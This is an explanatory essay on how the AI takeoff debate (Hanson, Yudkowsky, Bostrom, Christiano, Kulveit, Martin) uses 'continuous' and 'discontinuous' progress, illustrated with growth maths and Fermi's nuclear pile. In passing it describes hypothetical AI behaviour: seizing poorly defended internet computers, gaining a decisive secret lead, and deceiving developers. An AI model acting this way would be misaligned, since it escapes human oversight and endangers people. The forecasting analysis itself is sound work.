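# Continuous and discontinuous technological progress, and how the time scale decides what counts as sudden

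## How the two words entered the debate about AI

Technological progress is continuous when a measure of it rises in small increments, and discontinuous when the measure jumps. Real inventions can be hard to classify. In August 1858, Queen Victoria sent President Buchanan a greeting through a new telegraph cable on the bed of the Atlantic. News had previously crossed the ocean by ship in about ten days, so anyone used to waiting for letters could fairly have called the change sudden. But telegraph lines had run overland since the 1840s and under the English Channel since 1851. The Queen's message of about a hundred words took some sixteen hours to get through, and the cable failed within weeks. A lasting link came only in 1866.

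People who try to predict the course of artificial intelligence have argued since at least 2008 about how sudden its *takeoff* will be. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Some expect it to last decades, others hours.

### Three kinds of growth

Judging how sudden a takeoff would be requires a *metric*, the quantity whose change is in dispute, such as the time a message takes to arrive, the cost of a computation, or the world's economic output. The *trend* is the curve, usually a straight line or an exponential, that someone fits to the metric's past values and extends forward. The *doubling time* of a growing metric is how long it takes to become twice as large. The three metrics below are invented, and each starts at 10.

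| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Exponential | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| Hyperbolic | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 60 |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Going from 10 to 20 takes one year, and going from 20 to 40 takes two. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so its doubling time stays fixed, here at one year. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks as the quantity gets larger. The series in the table is 60 divided by the number of years left until year 6. It takes three years to go from 10 to 20, a year and a half from 20 to 40, and nine months from 40 to 80. At year 6 the formula gives infinity, though real growth would run out of materials or room first.

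None of these curves contains a *step*, an instantaneous change of level. The hyperbolic curve is smooth, but it would still look like an explosion to anyone living through year 5.

### Hard and soft takeoff, 2008

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves its own capabilities very quickly. A hard takeoff meant this kind of rapid self-improvement, and a soft takeoff meant a more gradual rise in capabilities.

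Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* (2008) bases its core argument on the difference between linear and exponential growth. A fixed investment in a bond earns the same return each year, so total returns follow the straight line y = mt. If the investor puts the returns into more bonds, growth is proportional to the amount already there, dy/dt = my, and the result is the exponential y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky argued that human brains had so far improved technology while staying much the same themselves, whereas an AI that rewrote its own code would be reinvesting in its ability to make improvements. He expected this loop either to peter out, because improvements failed to lead to further improvements, or to run away. A takeoff in between would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, a narrow range he called the "soft takeoff keyhole".

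He also considered other sources of abruptness. An AI with fifty years of slow self-improvement ahead of it might suddenly speed up by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet. Or an AI might become as good at AI theory as human researchers.

One reader objected that the constant m in the equation can take any value, so the equation draws no line between fast and slow. The objection is right about the equation, since an exponential with a small enough m grows very slowly for centuries. But Yudkowsky was relying on a different argument, which he gave in reply to another reader. He argued that humans mistake the range of speeds they know for the whole range there is, and that a self-improving AI would probably fall outside it and look to us either stuck or explosive. That reader replied that an AI would begin inside the range, because humans would do all the early work on it and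 build its parts. Neither had numbers to settle the question, and Yudkowsky said he did not believe anyone could predict the trajectory quantitatively.

Hanson estimated that an AI that went from unimportant to world-conquering in a week would need to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten), or about sixty doublings, one every 2.8 hours. He found nothing in economics or the usual historical comparisons to support growth that fast over so large a range. Yudkowsky replied that twenty orders of magnitude in a week did not sound right to him either, except perhaps at the very end. He pictured AI taking some number of years to reach a critical point and then climbing rapidly. Elsewhere in the debate he had said that "fast" meant weeks or hours, but he now wrote that a foom lasting two years would "still carry the weight of the argument".

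Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about more than duration. Hanson's own projection from past economic transitions was also fast, and Yudkowsky described it as an economy that doubles every month. Their deeper disagreement was about who would grow. Hanson expected many firms and tool-builders to advance together, copying and trading as they went, while Yudkowsky expected a single project to pull away from everyone else. When they debated in person in 2011, they argued over whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Yudkowsky summarized the two positions as "highly centralized" and "highly decentralized".

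### Bostrom's three durations, 2014

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long it would take to get from a machine of roughly human intelligence to one far beyond it. As the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises his categories, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The division had a practical purpose, since a slower takeoff gives people more time to act.

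Bostrom also offered a formula in which the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals *optimization power*, the effort going into improving it, divided by *recalcitrance*, the difficulty of making it smarter. The formula can produce all three growth curves. If outside engineers supply a constant effort and the difficulty does not change, intelligence rises in a straight line. If the system instead supplies the effort itself, in proportion to its own intelligence, growth is exponential. If the difficulty also falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, growth is hyperbolic.

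Bostrom thought that effort would increase once AI reached human level and that difficulty probably would not, so a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one. The guide disputes this argument and identifies its most doubtful step as the assumption that a high ratio of effort to difficulty would either produce explosive growth or mean that the system was about to take over its own improvement. The formula cannot settle this, because it is true by definition and does not specify how large effort or difficulty will be.

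Anyone could check a takeoff's duration against a calendar if people agreed on the categories and on when to start the clock, but they did not. The entry *AI takeoff* in the wiki of LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, counts anything lasting minutes, days or months as hard, so a three-month takeoff is hard there and moderate in Bostrom's scheme. A later report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, starts the clock much earlier, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020), and stops it at 100%. The same events could take ten years on that definition and one year on Bostrom's.

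The length of a takeoff also doesn't determine the shape of its curve. A two-day takeoff might be smooth when plotted by the minute, and a thirty-year takeoff might involve little change for twenty-nine years and then a sudden jump.

### Christiano's test, 2018

The shape of progress became the main subject in February 2018, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published the essay *Takeoff speeds* on his blog. Christiano (2018) contrasted fast takeoff, a breakthrough within a small group, with slow takeoff, a continuous acceleration. He thought slow takeoff was more likely, for two reasons. First, a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build it first. Second, an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world, with nearly as much effect on economic growth and military power.

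The name "slow" has caused trouble ever since. Christiano's view was that AI would have a *larger* impact sooner, because weaker systems would be changing the world before any superintelligence existed. Yudkowsky later called this phrasing disingenuous, because people who hold the slow view usually also expect the large impacts to arrive later, counting from today.

Christiano stated the slow view in a form that events could prove wrong. He predicted that world output would double over a "complete" period of four years before it first doubled within a single year. World output is the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year. At 3% annual growth, it doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

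The word "complete" is important. If output doubles within one year, the four years that end with that year will normally show a doubling as well, and the test would be empty if they counted. The four-year doubling has to be over before the one-year doubling begins. Two invented series for world output show the difference:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
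| Series A | 100 | 110 | 125 | 150 | 200 | 270 | 380 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Series B | 100 | 103 | 106 | 109 | 113 | 116 | 119 | 123 | 1,200 |

Series A passes because it doubles over the first four years, from 100 to 200, and does not double within a single year until the last one. Series B grows by 3% a year until year 7 and then rises almost tenfold. It fails because no four-year period before that leap has growth of more than about 13%. Both economies start and finish at the same size, but people in Series A would have had several years of unusual growth in which to notice the change.

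A curve can pass this test for a "slow" takeoff and still be alarming. The hyperbolic series from earlier, extended back two years, doubles from 7.5 to 15 between year −2 and year 2. Its first one-year doubling, from 30 to 60, begins in year 4, two years after that four-year doubling ends. Every hyperbola of this kind has the same two-year gap, whatever its scale.

AI Impacts, a research group, has since tried the test on estimates of past world output. The Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says that Christiano took over the gradualist side of the debate from Hanson, but still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

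### The conversations of 2021

On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky worked through Christiano's essay in a chat channel, quoting and answering it passage by passage, and then the two men talked. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), shows that on the test itself they disagreed outright. Christiano had described his opponents as expecting growth to go from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky said that this was not his view at all. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everybody fell over dead within seconds, with no 3,000% year on the way. If a machine's consumption of the solar system counted as the first one-year doubling, he was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come before it. (He also had objections to using output as the yardstick in the first place.)

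Yudkowsky and Christiano were closer on the word "continuous" than the labels imply. Yudkowsky granted that some part of the process would be continuous on some level, and that historians would be able to find earlier systems that pointed to the final one, but he denied that this was very informative. Christiano had argued that AI that was moderately good at improving itself would come before AI that excelled at it. Yudkowsky replied that the argument worked only if "before" meant five years before, and that it might mean five days.

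Both positions allow for a sequence of ever better systems, and the two men disagreed about the spacing between those systems. The usual shorthand of "soft" and "hard" takeoff hides this. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a later account of the exchange, describes soft takeoff as a continuous ramping up with no huge jumps, and hard takeoff as a phase change, like water turning to ice. By then, people had used "hard" to mean a runaway feedback loop, a short duration, a lone project in the lead, or a break in a curve. A person could consistently expect some of these without the others.

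### Why the difference mattered

The participants cared about these words because they were deciding how to prepare. If change is gradual, researchers can find and correct faults in weak systems before strong ones arrive, which CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives in its textbook as the main advantage of slow takeoff. If change is abrupt, they have to finish that work in advance, for systems nobody has seen. Christiano was planning for a world that AI had already transformed, and he thought his opponents were planning for one much like 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive lead. The prospect of such a lead also affects whether the conduct of one project matters most or that of a whole industry and its regulators. Participants also disagreed about how much warning the world would get. When Yudkowsky allowed in 2008 that a foom might take two years, Hanson pointed out that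 if the AI became visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

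## Continuity in mathematics and in ordinary speech

Yudkowsky could grant that AI progress would be continuous on some level because the mathematical meaning of the word rules out very little. A function is continuous at a point if its output stays as close as you like to its value there, provided the input stays close enough. In symbols, f is continuous at time t₀ if for every ε > 0, however small, there is some δ > 0 such that

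|f(t) − f(t₀)| < ε whenever |t − t₀| < δ.

Here ε is the largest change in output allowed, and δ is a stretch of time short enough to keep the change within that limit. A function is continuous if, at every point, such a δ exists for every ε, however small. The definition sets no minimum for δ, so it could be a year or a billionth of a second.

The Heaviside step function, which is 0 before time 0 and 1 from then on, is a simple example of a discontinuous function. For ε = 1/2, no δ works at time 0. However small δ is, some earlier moments are within δ of time 0, and at those moments the function differs from its value at time 0 by 1, which is more than ε.

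An S-curve, or sigmoid, can make the same climb without a break. Epidemics follow this shape, as the blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* explains: total cases grow exponentially at first, then level off as the disease runs out of people to infect. The standard formula is

f(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t/τ)),

where τ (the Greek letter tau) sets how long the climb takes. The curve passes one half at t = 0, where it is steepest, with a slope of 1/(4τ). It reaches any given fraction p at t = τ ln(p/(1 − p)). That puts 10% at −τ ln 9 and 90% at τ ln 9, so the rise from 10% to 90% takes 2τ ln 9, or about 4.4τ. If τ is one week, the rise takes 31 days.

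| Week | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S-curve, τ = 1 week | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The slope never exceeds 1/(4τ), so δ = 4τε satisfies the definition everywhere on the curve. The curve is equally continuous whether τ is a week or a second, although for a tolerance of one percentage point, δ is just under seven hours in the first case and 0.04 seconds in the second.

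Weekly readings easily distinguish the two rows of the table. Suppose instead that the *sampling interval*, the time between measurements, is a year. If the middle of the climb falls halfway between two readings, the S-curve gives about five trillionths at the first and falls short of 1 by the same amount at the second. No real instrument could distinguish those values from 0 and 1. The chance that a reading lands between 10% and 90% is about one in twelve. Even then, the record might be 0, 0.5, 1, which two steps of half the size would also produce.

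### Five uses of "discontinuous"

People who argue about takeoff seldom use "continuous" in its mathematical sense. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* points out that one can model even a hard takeoff as a continuous function. In these debates, "discontinuous" has at least five meanings.

The clearest kind of discontinuity is a step in the level of a metric. According to Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, the record for the longest suspension-bridge span rose from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, an average of 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres. A record like this changes only when a longer bridge opens, so its graph is a step function in the strict sense.

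A *change of slope* is a lasting change in the rate of progress without a jump in the level. When a car factory opens a second assembly line, the total number of cars it has built starts to rise twice as fast but does not jump. Its daily output does jump, so the same event is a change of slope in one metric and a step in another. Sammy Martin, a researcher at the Transformative Futures Institute, counts both changes of slope and steps as discontinuities in *Modelling Continuous Progress* (2020).

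People often call very fast growth discontinuous, even when it is smooth. The Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such growth to the face of Mount Everest, where points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height, but which nobody would want to ski down. The post takes its example from Tom Davidson's Open Philanthropy report, which measures takeoff from 20% automation to 100%. Davidson expected this to take about three years.

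Others use "discontinuity" to mean a departure from the past trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a technological discontinuity as an advance that pushes a metric substantially above the level expected from past progress, and measures its size in years of progress at the past rate. The George Washington Bridge qualifies because it added 500 metres to the record, which would have taken more than a century at the past rate of 3.8 metres a year. A metric can move in steps and still follow its trend, as the record would have done if engineers had opened a bridge 38 metres longer than the last one every ten years. A metric whose growth accelerates smoothly from 3% a year to 30% leaves its trend without a step.

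Whether something departs from the trend also depends on which trend one draws. Martin notes that world output over the last 10,000 years fits a hyperbola, so one could call the whole record continuous, although the Industrial Revolution seems sudden on a scale of millennia.

Finally, people call an event discontinuous when it surprises them, and whether it does depends on what they knew beforehand. Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, astonished much of the American public in October 1957, although the Soviet Union had announced in 1955 that it planned to launch a satellite.

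### Kulveit's two cliffs

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit considers a true step fundamentally different from a steep S-curve, because a true step can represent a change of category. He drew both as cliffs in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022). The S-curve looked just like the Heaviside step from a distance but climbed without a break.

He argued more broadly that people's intuitions about whether the world contains true steps or only "steep bits" are among the few main factors behind all disagreements about AI safety, including many unrelated to the speed of takeoff.

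Researchers who expect progress to come in steps tend to sort AI systems into two kinds. A system either lacks general reasoning or has it. It is either too weak to kill anyone or help make later systems safe, or strong enough to do both. It deceives people either incompetently or too well for anyone to notice. On this view, safety methods that work on one kind fail on the other. Researchers who expect steep but unbroken curves look for systems in between, such as one that tries to deceive its developers and is bad at it. Kulveit argued that such systems would give people warning and more than one chance to get things right.

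He acknowledged that progress could in principle be continuous in one respect and not in another, but he thought that in practice people who assume a jump in one variable soon assume jumps in the others. He guessed that these intuitions come more from how people do mathematics than from observations, and that clever researchers can reinterpret most observations to fit them. He gave the example of Christiano and Yudkowsky, whose views seemed to him to have moved very little closer between 2018 and late 2021.

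One persistent disagreement is weak evidence for a claim about a whole field, and a reader found a problem with Kulveit's example. Kulveit had listed thirteen points from a recent essay by Yudkowsky on the dangers of AI that he thought relied heavily on discontinuity. The reader replied that several of them rely on the order of events instead. If AI becomes able to kill everyone before it becomes able to protect the world from other dangerous AI, that order is a problem even if both abilities grow smoothly. The reader was right, so two people could agree on how smoothly each ability will grow and still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

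Another reader brought up Yudkowsky's concession that some curves would look continuous in hindsight. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares doubted that these would be the curves with the most practical impact, or that anyone could identify them in advance. Kulveit answered that he expected jumps in some quantities that nobody really cares about, so the dispute was about the quantities that matter.

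Continuity also depends on what one plots a quantity against. Kulveit gave the example of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go-playing programs. He thought the jump in ability looked much smaller when plotted against "learning effort spent" instead of the date. Changing the axis can also create a jump. One reader imagined an AI that starts to improve itself on a fixed supply of computing power. Its ability might rise smoothly over time but would go straight up on a graph against computing power.

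### Whether measurements could settle it

A basic objection to the distinction between the two cliffs is that measurements are always finite in number, and one can draw either a continuous curve or a curve with steps through any finite set of points. More frequent readings shrink the gaps between points, but a steep enough S-curve will still fit inside a gap.

Economists face a version of this problem when they use a *regression discontinuity design*, which estimates the effect of a policy from a jump at a cut-off. For example, if students who score 60 or more on an exam get a scholarship, a researcher might compare the later earnings of students just above and just below 60. Kamat (2015), in *On Nonparametric Inference in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, proved that under the assumptions most of this literature uses, no test can reliably detect such a jump while keeping false positives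 rare.

A test's *size* is the highest rate at which it finds an effect that isn't there, and its *power* is the rate at which it finds one that is. Kamat proved that the power can never exceed the size. If a test gives false alarms at most 5% of the time, it will detect a real jump at most 5% of the time, which is no better than reporting a jump at random 5% of the time. This is because a case with a real jump can be turned into one without a jump by changing it only within a narrow band around the cut-off. If the band is narrow enough, the sample will almost certainly contain nobody inside it, and the data will then look the same in both cases.

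Stronger assumptions can avoid this problem. Kamat showed that one existing test has the right error rate in large samples if the researcher fixes limits in advance, including a limit on how steep the curves may be near the cut-off. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) finds similar impossibilities in models of economic time series, but stresses that this does not mean valid inference is always out of reach.

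The same remedy works for arguments about technology. Mathematicians call a function *Lipschitz continuous* if there is some constant K such that |f(t) − f(s)| ≤ K|t − s| for every pair of times t and s. K limits how fast the function can change. The S-curve with a τ of one week never rises faster than 0.25 a week, while a step exceeds every limit. A single week's measurements could refute the claim that scores on a particular test will never rise by more than 25 percentage points in a week, whereas no set of measurements could refute the claim that AI progress will be continuous. The difficulty then is to justify one limit over another, which mathematics doesn't help with.

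### Objections to the name

One LessWrong writer has argued that "continuous takeoff" is simply a bad name, because continuity has little to do with whether anyone can predict a curve. The argument uses four functions:

| | Easy to extend from early data | Hard to extend from early data |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Straight line | S-curve |
| Discontinuous | Rounding to the nearest whole number | A single step |

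The rounding function jumps at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on, and anyone who has seen a few of the jumps can predict the rest. An S-curve never jumps, but it is almost impossible to tell from its early part where it will level off. For example, 1/(1 + e^(−t)) levels off at 1 and 10/(1 + 10e^(−t)) levels off at 10, but both start out growing like e^t. At t = −4 they have reached 0.0180 and 0.0183, a difference of less than 2%, so a forecaster with slightly noisy data could not tell which one would end up ten times higher.

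The same writer suggested picturing both camps' views as separate insights arriving at random. In Christiano's view the insights are small and frequent, while in Yudkowsky's they are large and rare. Strictly speaking, progress is discontinuous in both. Suppose that small insights add 1 point each and arrive on average a hundred times per decade, while large ones add 50 points each and arrive on average twice per decade. Expected progress is 100 points per decade either way, but it is harder to forecast when the insights are large. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically stray from the average, is about 71 points with large insights and 10 with small ones. There is also a 14% chance that a decade will pass without a large insight.

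The writer concluded that the two camps really disagree about how much future AI progress will resemble past progress. They proposed replacing "continuous" and "discontinuous" with "historical" and "ahistorical", "regular" and "irregular", or "historical" and "unprecedented", with "smooth" and "rough" as a fallback.

The argument against the old name is sound, but most of the new names also have problems. "Smooth" fails for the same reason as "continuous", since an S-curve is smooth and the rounding function isn't. "Historical" is an odd label for Christiano's view, because neither his four-year doubling of world output nor his one-year doubling would look much like the recent past. His claim that weaker systems will come first could be true even if growth were faster than ever before. "Regular" is better because it covers both the straight line and the rounding function, but it also covers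 a hyperbola, which goes to infinity.

The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* recommends "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", mainly to stop people from confusing the shape of a takeoff with its date. These words describe how steep a change is but not whether anyone could have seen it coming, so a forecaster would still need to name the metric and the trend.

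### Martin's model

In his 2020 model, Martin treats suddenness and speed as separate quantities. He started from Bostrom's formula, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to effort divided by difficulty. Let I be the system's intelligence and c a constant effort from outside, and suppose difficulty is proportional to 1/I. Without self-improvement, dI/dt = cI, so I grows exponentially. If the system adds all of its own intelligence to the effort, dI/dt = (c + I)I, and I reaches infinity in a finite time. In Bostrom's scenario, growth switches from the first equation to the second when the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes online.

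Martin replaced the switch with a gradual transition. His model amounts to

dI/dt = (c + s × f(I) × I) × I, where f(I) = 1/(1 + e^(−d(I − A))).

The function f is the fraction of the system's intelligence that it can use to improve itself. It is again an S-curve, but plotted against intelligence instead of time. A is the level of intelligence that Martin identifies with AGI, s is the overall strength of self-improvement, and d is the strength of the discontinuity.

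Take A = 4. With d = 0.5, a system at level 1 can already use 18% of its intelligence on itself, and a system at level 3 can use 38%. With d = 5, those figures are practically zero and 0.7%, but at level 5 the fraction is over 99%. As d goes to infinity, f becomes a true step from 0 to 1. (At d = 0 the formula would give one half everywhere, so Martin set f to 0 by hand to represent no self-improvement at all.)

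Even when d is infinite, the system's intelligence rises continuously. If c and s are both 1, its growth rate jumps from 4 to 20 as the system passes level 4, so Martin's most discontinuous case is, in the terms used earlier, a change of slope.

When Martin lowered d, growth exceeded the exponential trend earlier and the transition became gentler. In one comparison the system reached AGI at time 1.5 with d = 0.5, but only after time 2 with a true step. This fits Christiano's view that a gradual takeoff means a larger impact sooner. But the assumptions guarantee the result, because a lower d gives the system more power to improve itself at every level below A. The comparison also keeps A fixed. Ordinary growth today would not be evidence against a nearby sharp threshold, so someone who believes in such a threshold can reasonably suspect that it is close. In that case the sudden takeoff might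 come first.

Speed also depends on s. With s = 0.1, takeoff was much slower, even when self-improvement switched on fairly abruptly. Martin needed a fairly high s as well as a low d to reproduce Christiano's four-year doubling before a one-year doubling. With s = 5, c = 1, a starting level of 1 and A = 3, he scaled the model so that ordinary growth matched the world economy's doubling time of about 23 years. A gradual version then doubled in 9 years, again in 4, and again in about 1. The version with a true step grew at the old rate until the threshold, then doubled in about a year. Martin called the scaling "irresponsible", and these were the second set of parameters he had tried.

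Any version of Martin's model with some self-improvement eventually goes to infinity, which no real machine could do. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), argues that a common way of modelling self-improvement conflates two very different kinds of explosive growth. Martin's model also provides no basis for choosing a value of d. He chose it by hand, and the true value would depend on whether a machine can improve itself a little with only some of the necessary abilities, or only once it has all of them.

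## Smooth causes and abrupt effects: the nuclear pile and the argument about precursors

A *threshold* is a value of one variable at which the behaviour of another changes in kind. Martin had to choose by hand how sharp to make his threshold, but the builders of the first nuclear reactor could calculate and measure theirs. Since 2008, Yudkowsky has used their reactor as an example of a smooth cause with an abrupt effect.

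The physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built a nuclear reactor in a squash court under the stands of a University of Chicago stadium in October and November 1942. They called it a pile because it was a stack of 57 layers of graphite, with lumps of uranium and uranium oxide embedded in them. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some of these split other uranium atoms, while the rest escape from the pile or run into atoms that absorb them. To keep the reaction down, the team slid strips of cadmium, a strong absorber of neutrons, into slots in the pile.

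Whether such a reaction keeps going depends on the *multiplication factor*, k, the average number of neutrons from one fission (the splitting of one atom) that cause another fission. If k is below 1, every chain of fissions eventually dies out. If k is above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially until something stops it.

Atomic Archive, a history website, describes the pile's first run, on 2 December 1942, in *Assembly for the Test* and *Time Out for Lunch*. Fermi had a colleague pull the last cadmium rod out in steps. After each step the counters clicked faster, and the pen on the chart recorder rose and then settled where Fermi had predicted. At 3:25 in the afternoon he asked for the rod to be pulled out another foot and said that this time the trace would keep climbing. The clicks merged into a roar, and the team had to change the recorder's scale repeatedly. Accounts of how long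 the reaction ran differ widely, from 4.5 minutes in Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) to 28 minutes in Atomic Archive's *The Curve is Exponential*.

### One law of growth, two time scales

Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, put k at about 1.0006 with all the cadmium removed, so each generation of neutrons was about 0.06% larger than the one before. At that rate, the number of neutrons doubles in ln 2/ln k generations, or about 1,155. If the doubling took two minutes, as in Yudkowsky's account, each generation lasted about a tenth of a second.

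(Fermi himself gave a doubling time of roughly one minute and a "relaxation time" of about two. These figures roughly agree if he meant the time to grow by a factor of e, about 2.72, because the doubling time would then be 83 seconds. A generation would still have lasted at least a twentieth of a second.)

That is a long time for a neutron, since most neutrons in a graphite pile cause their next fission within about a thousandth of a second. But about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 are *delayed*, meaning that fragments of the split atoms release them about 13 seconds later on average. Since 0.65% of 13 seconds is 0.08 seconds, these neutrons account for nearly all of the average generation time. Without them, a pile with the same k would have doubled its output about every 1.2 seconds, and Fermi could hardly have controlled it by hand. They slowed the pile so much that the relaxation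 time was about four hours when the rod was only a centimetre past the critical position.

The delayed neutrons slow the reaction only as long as it depends on them. If k exceeds 1 by more than the delayed share, the *prompt* neutrons, which come out at once, can sustain the chain alone. *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction* (1945) describes how Baker, Bistline and colleagues deliberately crossed this second threshold at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. They dropped a slug of uranium compound through a hole in a larger assembly of the same material, so that the prompt reaction could run for only about a hundredth of a second. In that time the number of neutrons rose by a factor of up to a trillion, or about forty doublings. At two minutes per doubling, the same rise would take 80 minutes.

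In a bomb, a generation takes about 10 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). The next table applies the same growth law to both cases. It assumes that a steady source adds one new neutron in every generation, so that after n generations there are

1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − kⁿ)/(1 − k)

neutrons, or simply n of them if k is exactly 1.

| Generations | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at 0.1 seconds each | 10 seconds | 100 seconds | 17 minutes |
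| Time at 10 nanoseconds each | 1 microsecond | 10 microseconds | 100 microseconds |
| Neutrons if k = 0.999 | 95 | 632 | 1,000 |
| Neutrons if k = 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Neutrons if k = 1.001 | 105 | 1,717 | 21.9 million |

After 100 generations, the three cases are almost the same. After 10,000, the first has levelled off and the third is more than 20,000 times larger. For any fixed number of generations, the count changes smoothly as k passes 1, and only the eventual outcome changes in kind. Someone standing next to the pile would have had minutes to see which case they were in, but nobody could react to anything that happens in 100 microseconds. (A real bomb has a much higher k and needs far fewer generations.)

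### The warning below the threshold

When k is below 1, kⁿ shrinks towards zero and the number of neutrons settles at 1/(1 − k). This is 10 neutrons at k = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. The number therefore climbs steeply before the pile reaches the threshold, and Fermi's team used this climb to work out when the pile would reach it.

Every night during construction, they left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and the next morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. In the selection of Fermi's results below, A is the foil's activity in counts per minute, and R is the pile's effective radius in centimetres.

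| Layers built | 15 | 29 | 36 | 45 | 51 | 54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 221 | 470 | 1,360 | 4,400 | 12,400 |
| R²/A | 390 | 229 | 149 | 70 | 25 | 9.5 |

With the cadmium out, A had no upper limit at layer 57, but a straight line through its readings at layers 45 and 51 gives only about 7,400 counts there. Fermi plotted R²/A instead of A. This quantity falls to zero where A would become infinite, and its curve is much closer to a straight line. A line through the values at layers 15 and 29 reaches zero near layer 49, one through layers 45 and 51 near layer 54, and one through layers 51 and 54 near layer 56, which is where Fermi put the threshold. The early estimates erred on the safe side by placing the threshold at too few layers.

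Calculations made before construction were a worse guide. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, reports that the pile became critical at only three quarters of the height needed on the most cautious estimates. Experiments on smaller piles had given values of k that were slightly too low. A team that trusted those values and stopped measuring would have kept adding layers well past the threshold.

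There were signs that the pile was about to sustain a chain reaction, but only people who plotted the right variable could see them. Fermi knew which variable to plot because he had a theory of how chain reactions work.

### Yudkowsky's five sources of discontinuity

Yudkowsky told the story of the pile in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a post from his 2008 debate with Hanson, as an example of a *cycle*, a process whose output feeds back into its input. He warned that Fermi would have endangered students at the University of Chicago if he had merely assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56. The warning is fair, although the delayed neutrons would have given Fermi some time to react even if he had made that mistake. At two minutes per doubling, the pile's output would have taken another twenty minutes to rise from the half a watt it produced that day to about 500 watts.

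A *cascade* is a series of different developments in which each makes the next more likely. For example, farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debts, and those records to writing. Yudkowsky suspected a similar cascade in human evolution, in which better models of other minds led to language, and language led to politics and a greater advantage in outwitting rivals. In his view, natural selection could produce a sudden gain in ability this way while acting at a constant rate.

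An *insight* is knowledge that makes many different problems easier to solve, as Newton's calculus did. In a follow-up post, Yudkowsky added two more sources: *recursion*, in which an AI redesigns its own thinking, and *magic*, his word for feats that nobody would have thought of beforehand.

Of the five, only the cycle had a measurable number. Yudkowsky admitted that the comparison with AI was inexact, because a pile repeats the same reaction, whereas a program that improves itself has to find a new improvement each time. He thought one could still ask what the AI's average multiplication factor was, but he had no estimate.

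One reader argued that the story counted against Yudkowsky. Fermi had used a well-tested theory to make a precise prediction, and in this debate Hanson claimed to have a theory, while Yudkowsky kept warning that predictions can fail. A second reader answered that Hanson had only drawn a rough line through a few historical events, which was nothing like Fermi's detailed mechanism. But Yudkowsky had no mathematical or physical model either, so this reader thought the story showed only that a sudden change of regime was plausible. This seems right, since the pile shows that smooth causes can have abrupt effects but leaves open whether AI has such a threshold, where it lies and how long a "generation" would last.

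### Christiano's argument and its second premise

Yudkowsky returned to the pile in the 2021 conversation with Christiano. He wrote that physics is continuous, but its results do not always "look smooth to a human brain". He said that there had been an almost critical pile "one hour earlier" than the first critical one.

He was answering an argument about *precursors*, earlier and weaker versions of a technology. Its premises are Christiano's two reasons for expecting a gradual takeoff:

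1. Before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI will have almost as large an effect on the world.
3. So the largest effects will come after effects that were already very large.

Christiano wrote in *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018) that this kind of argument has a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

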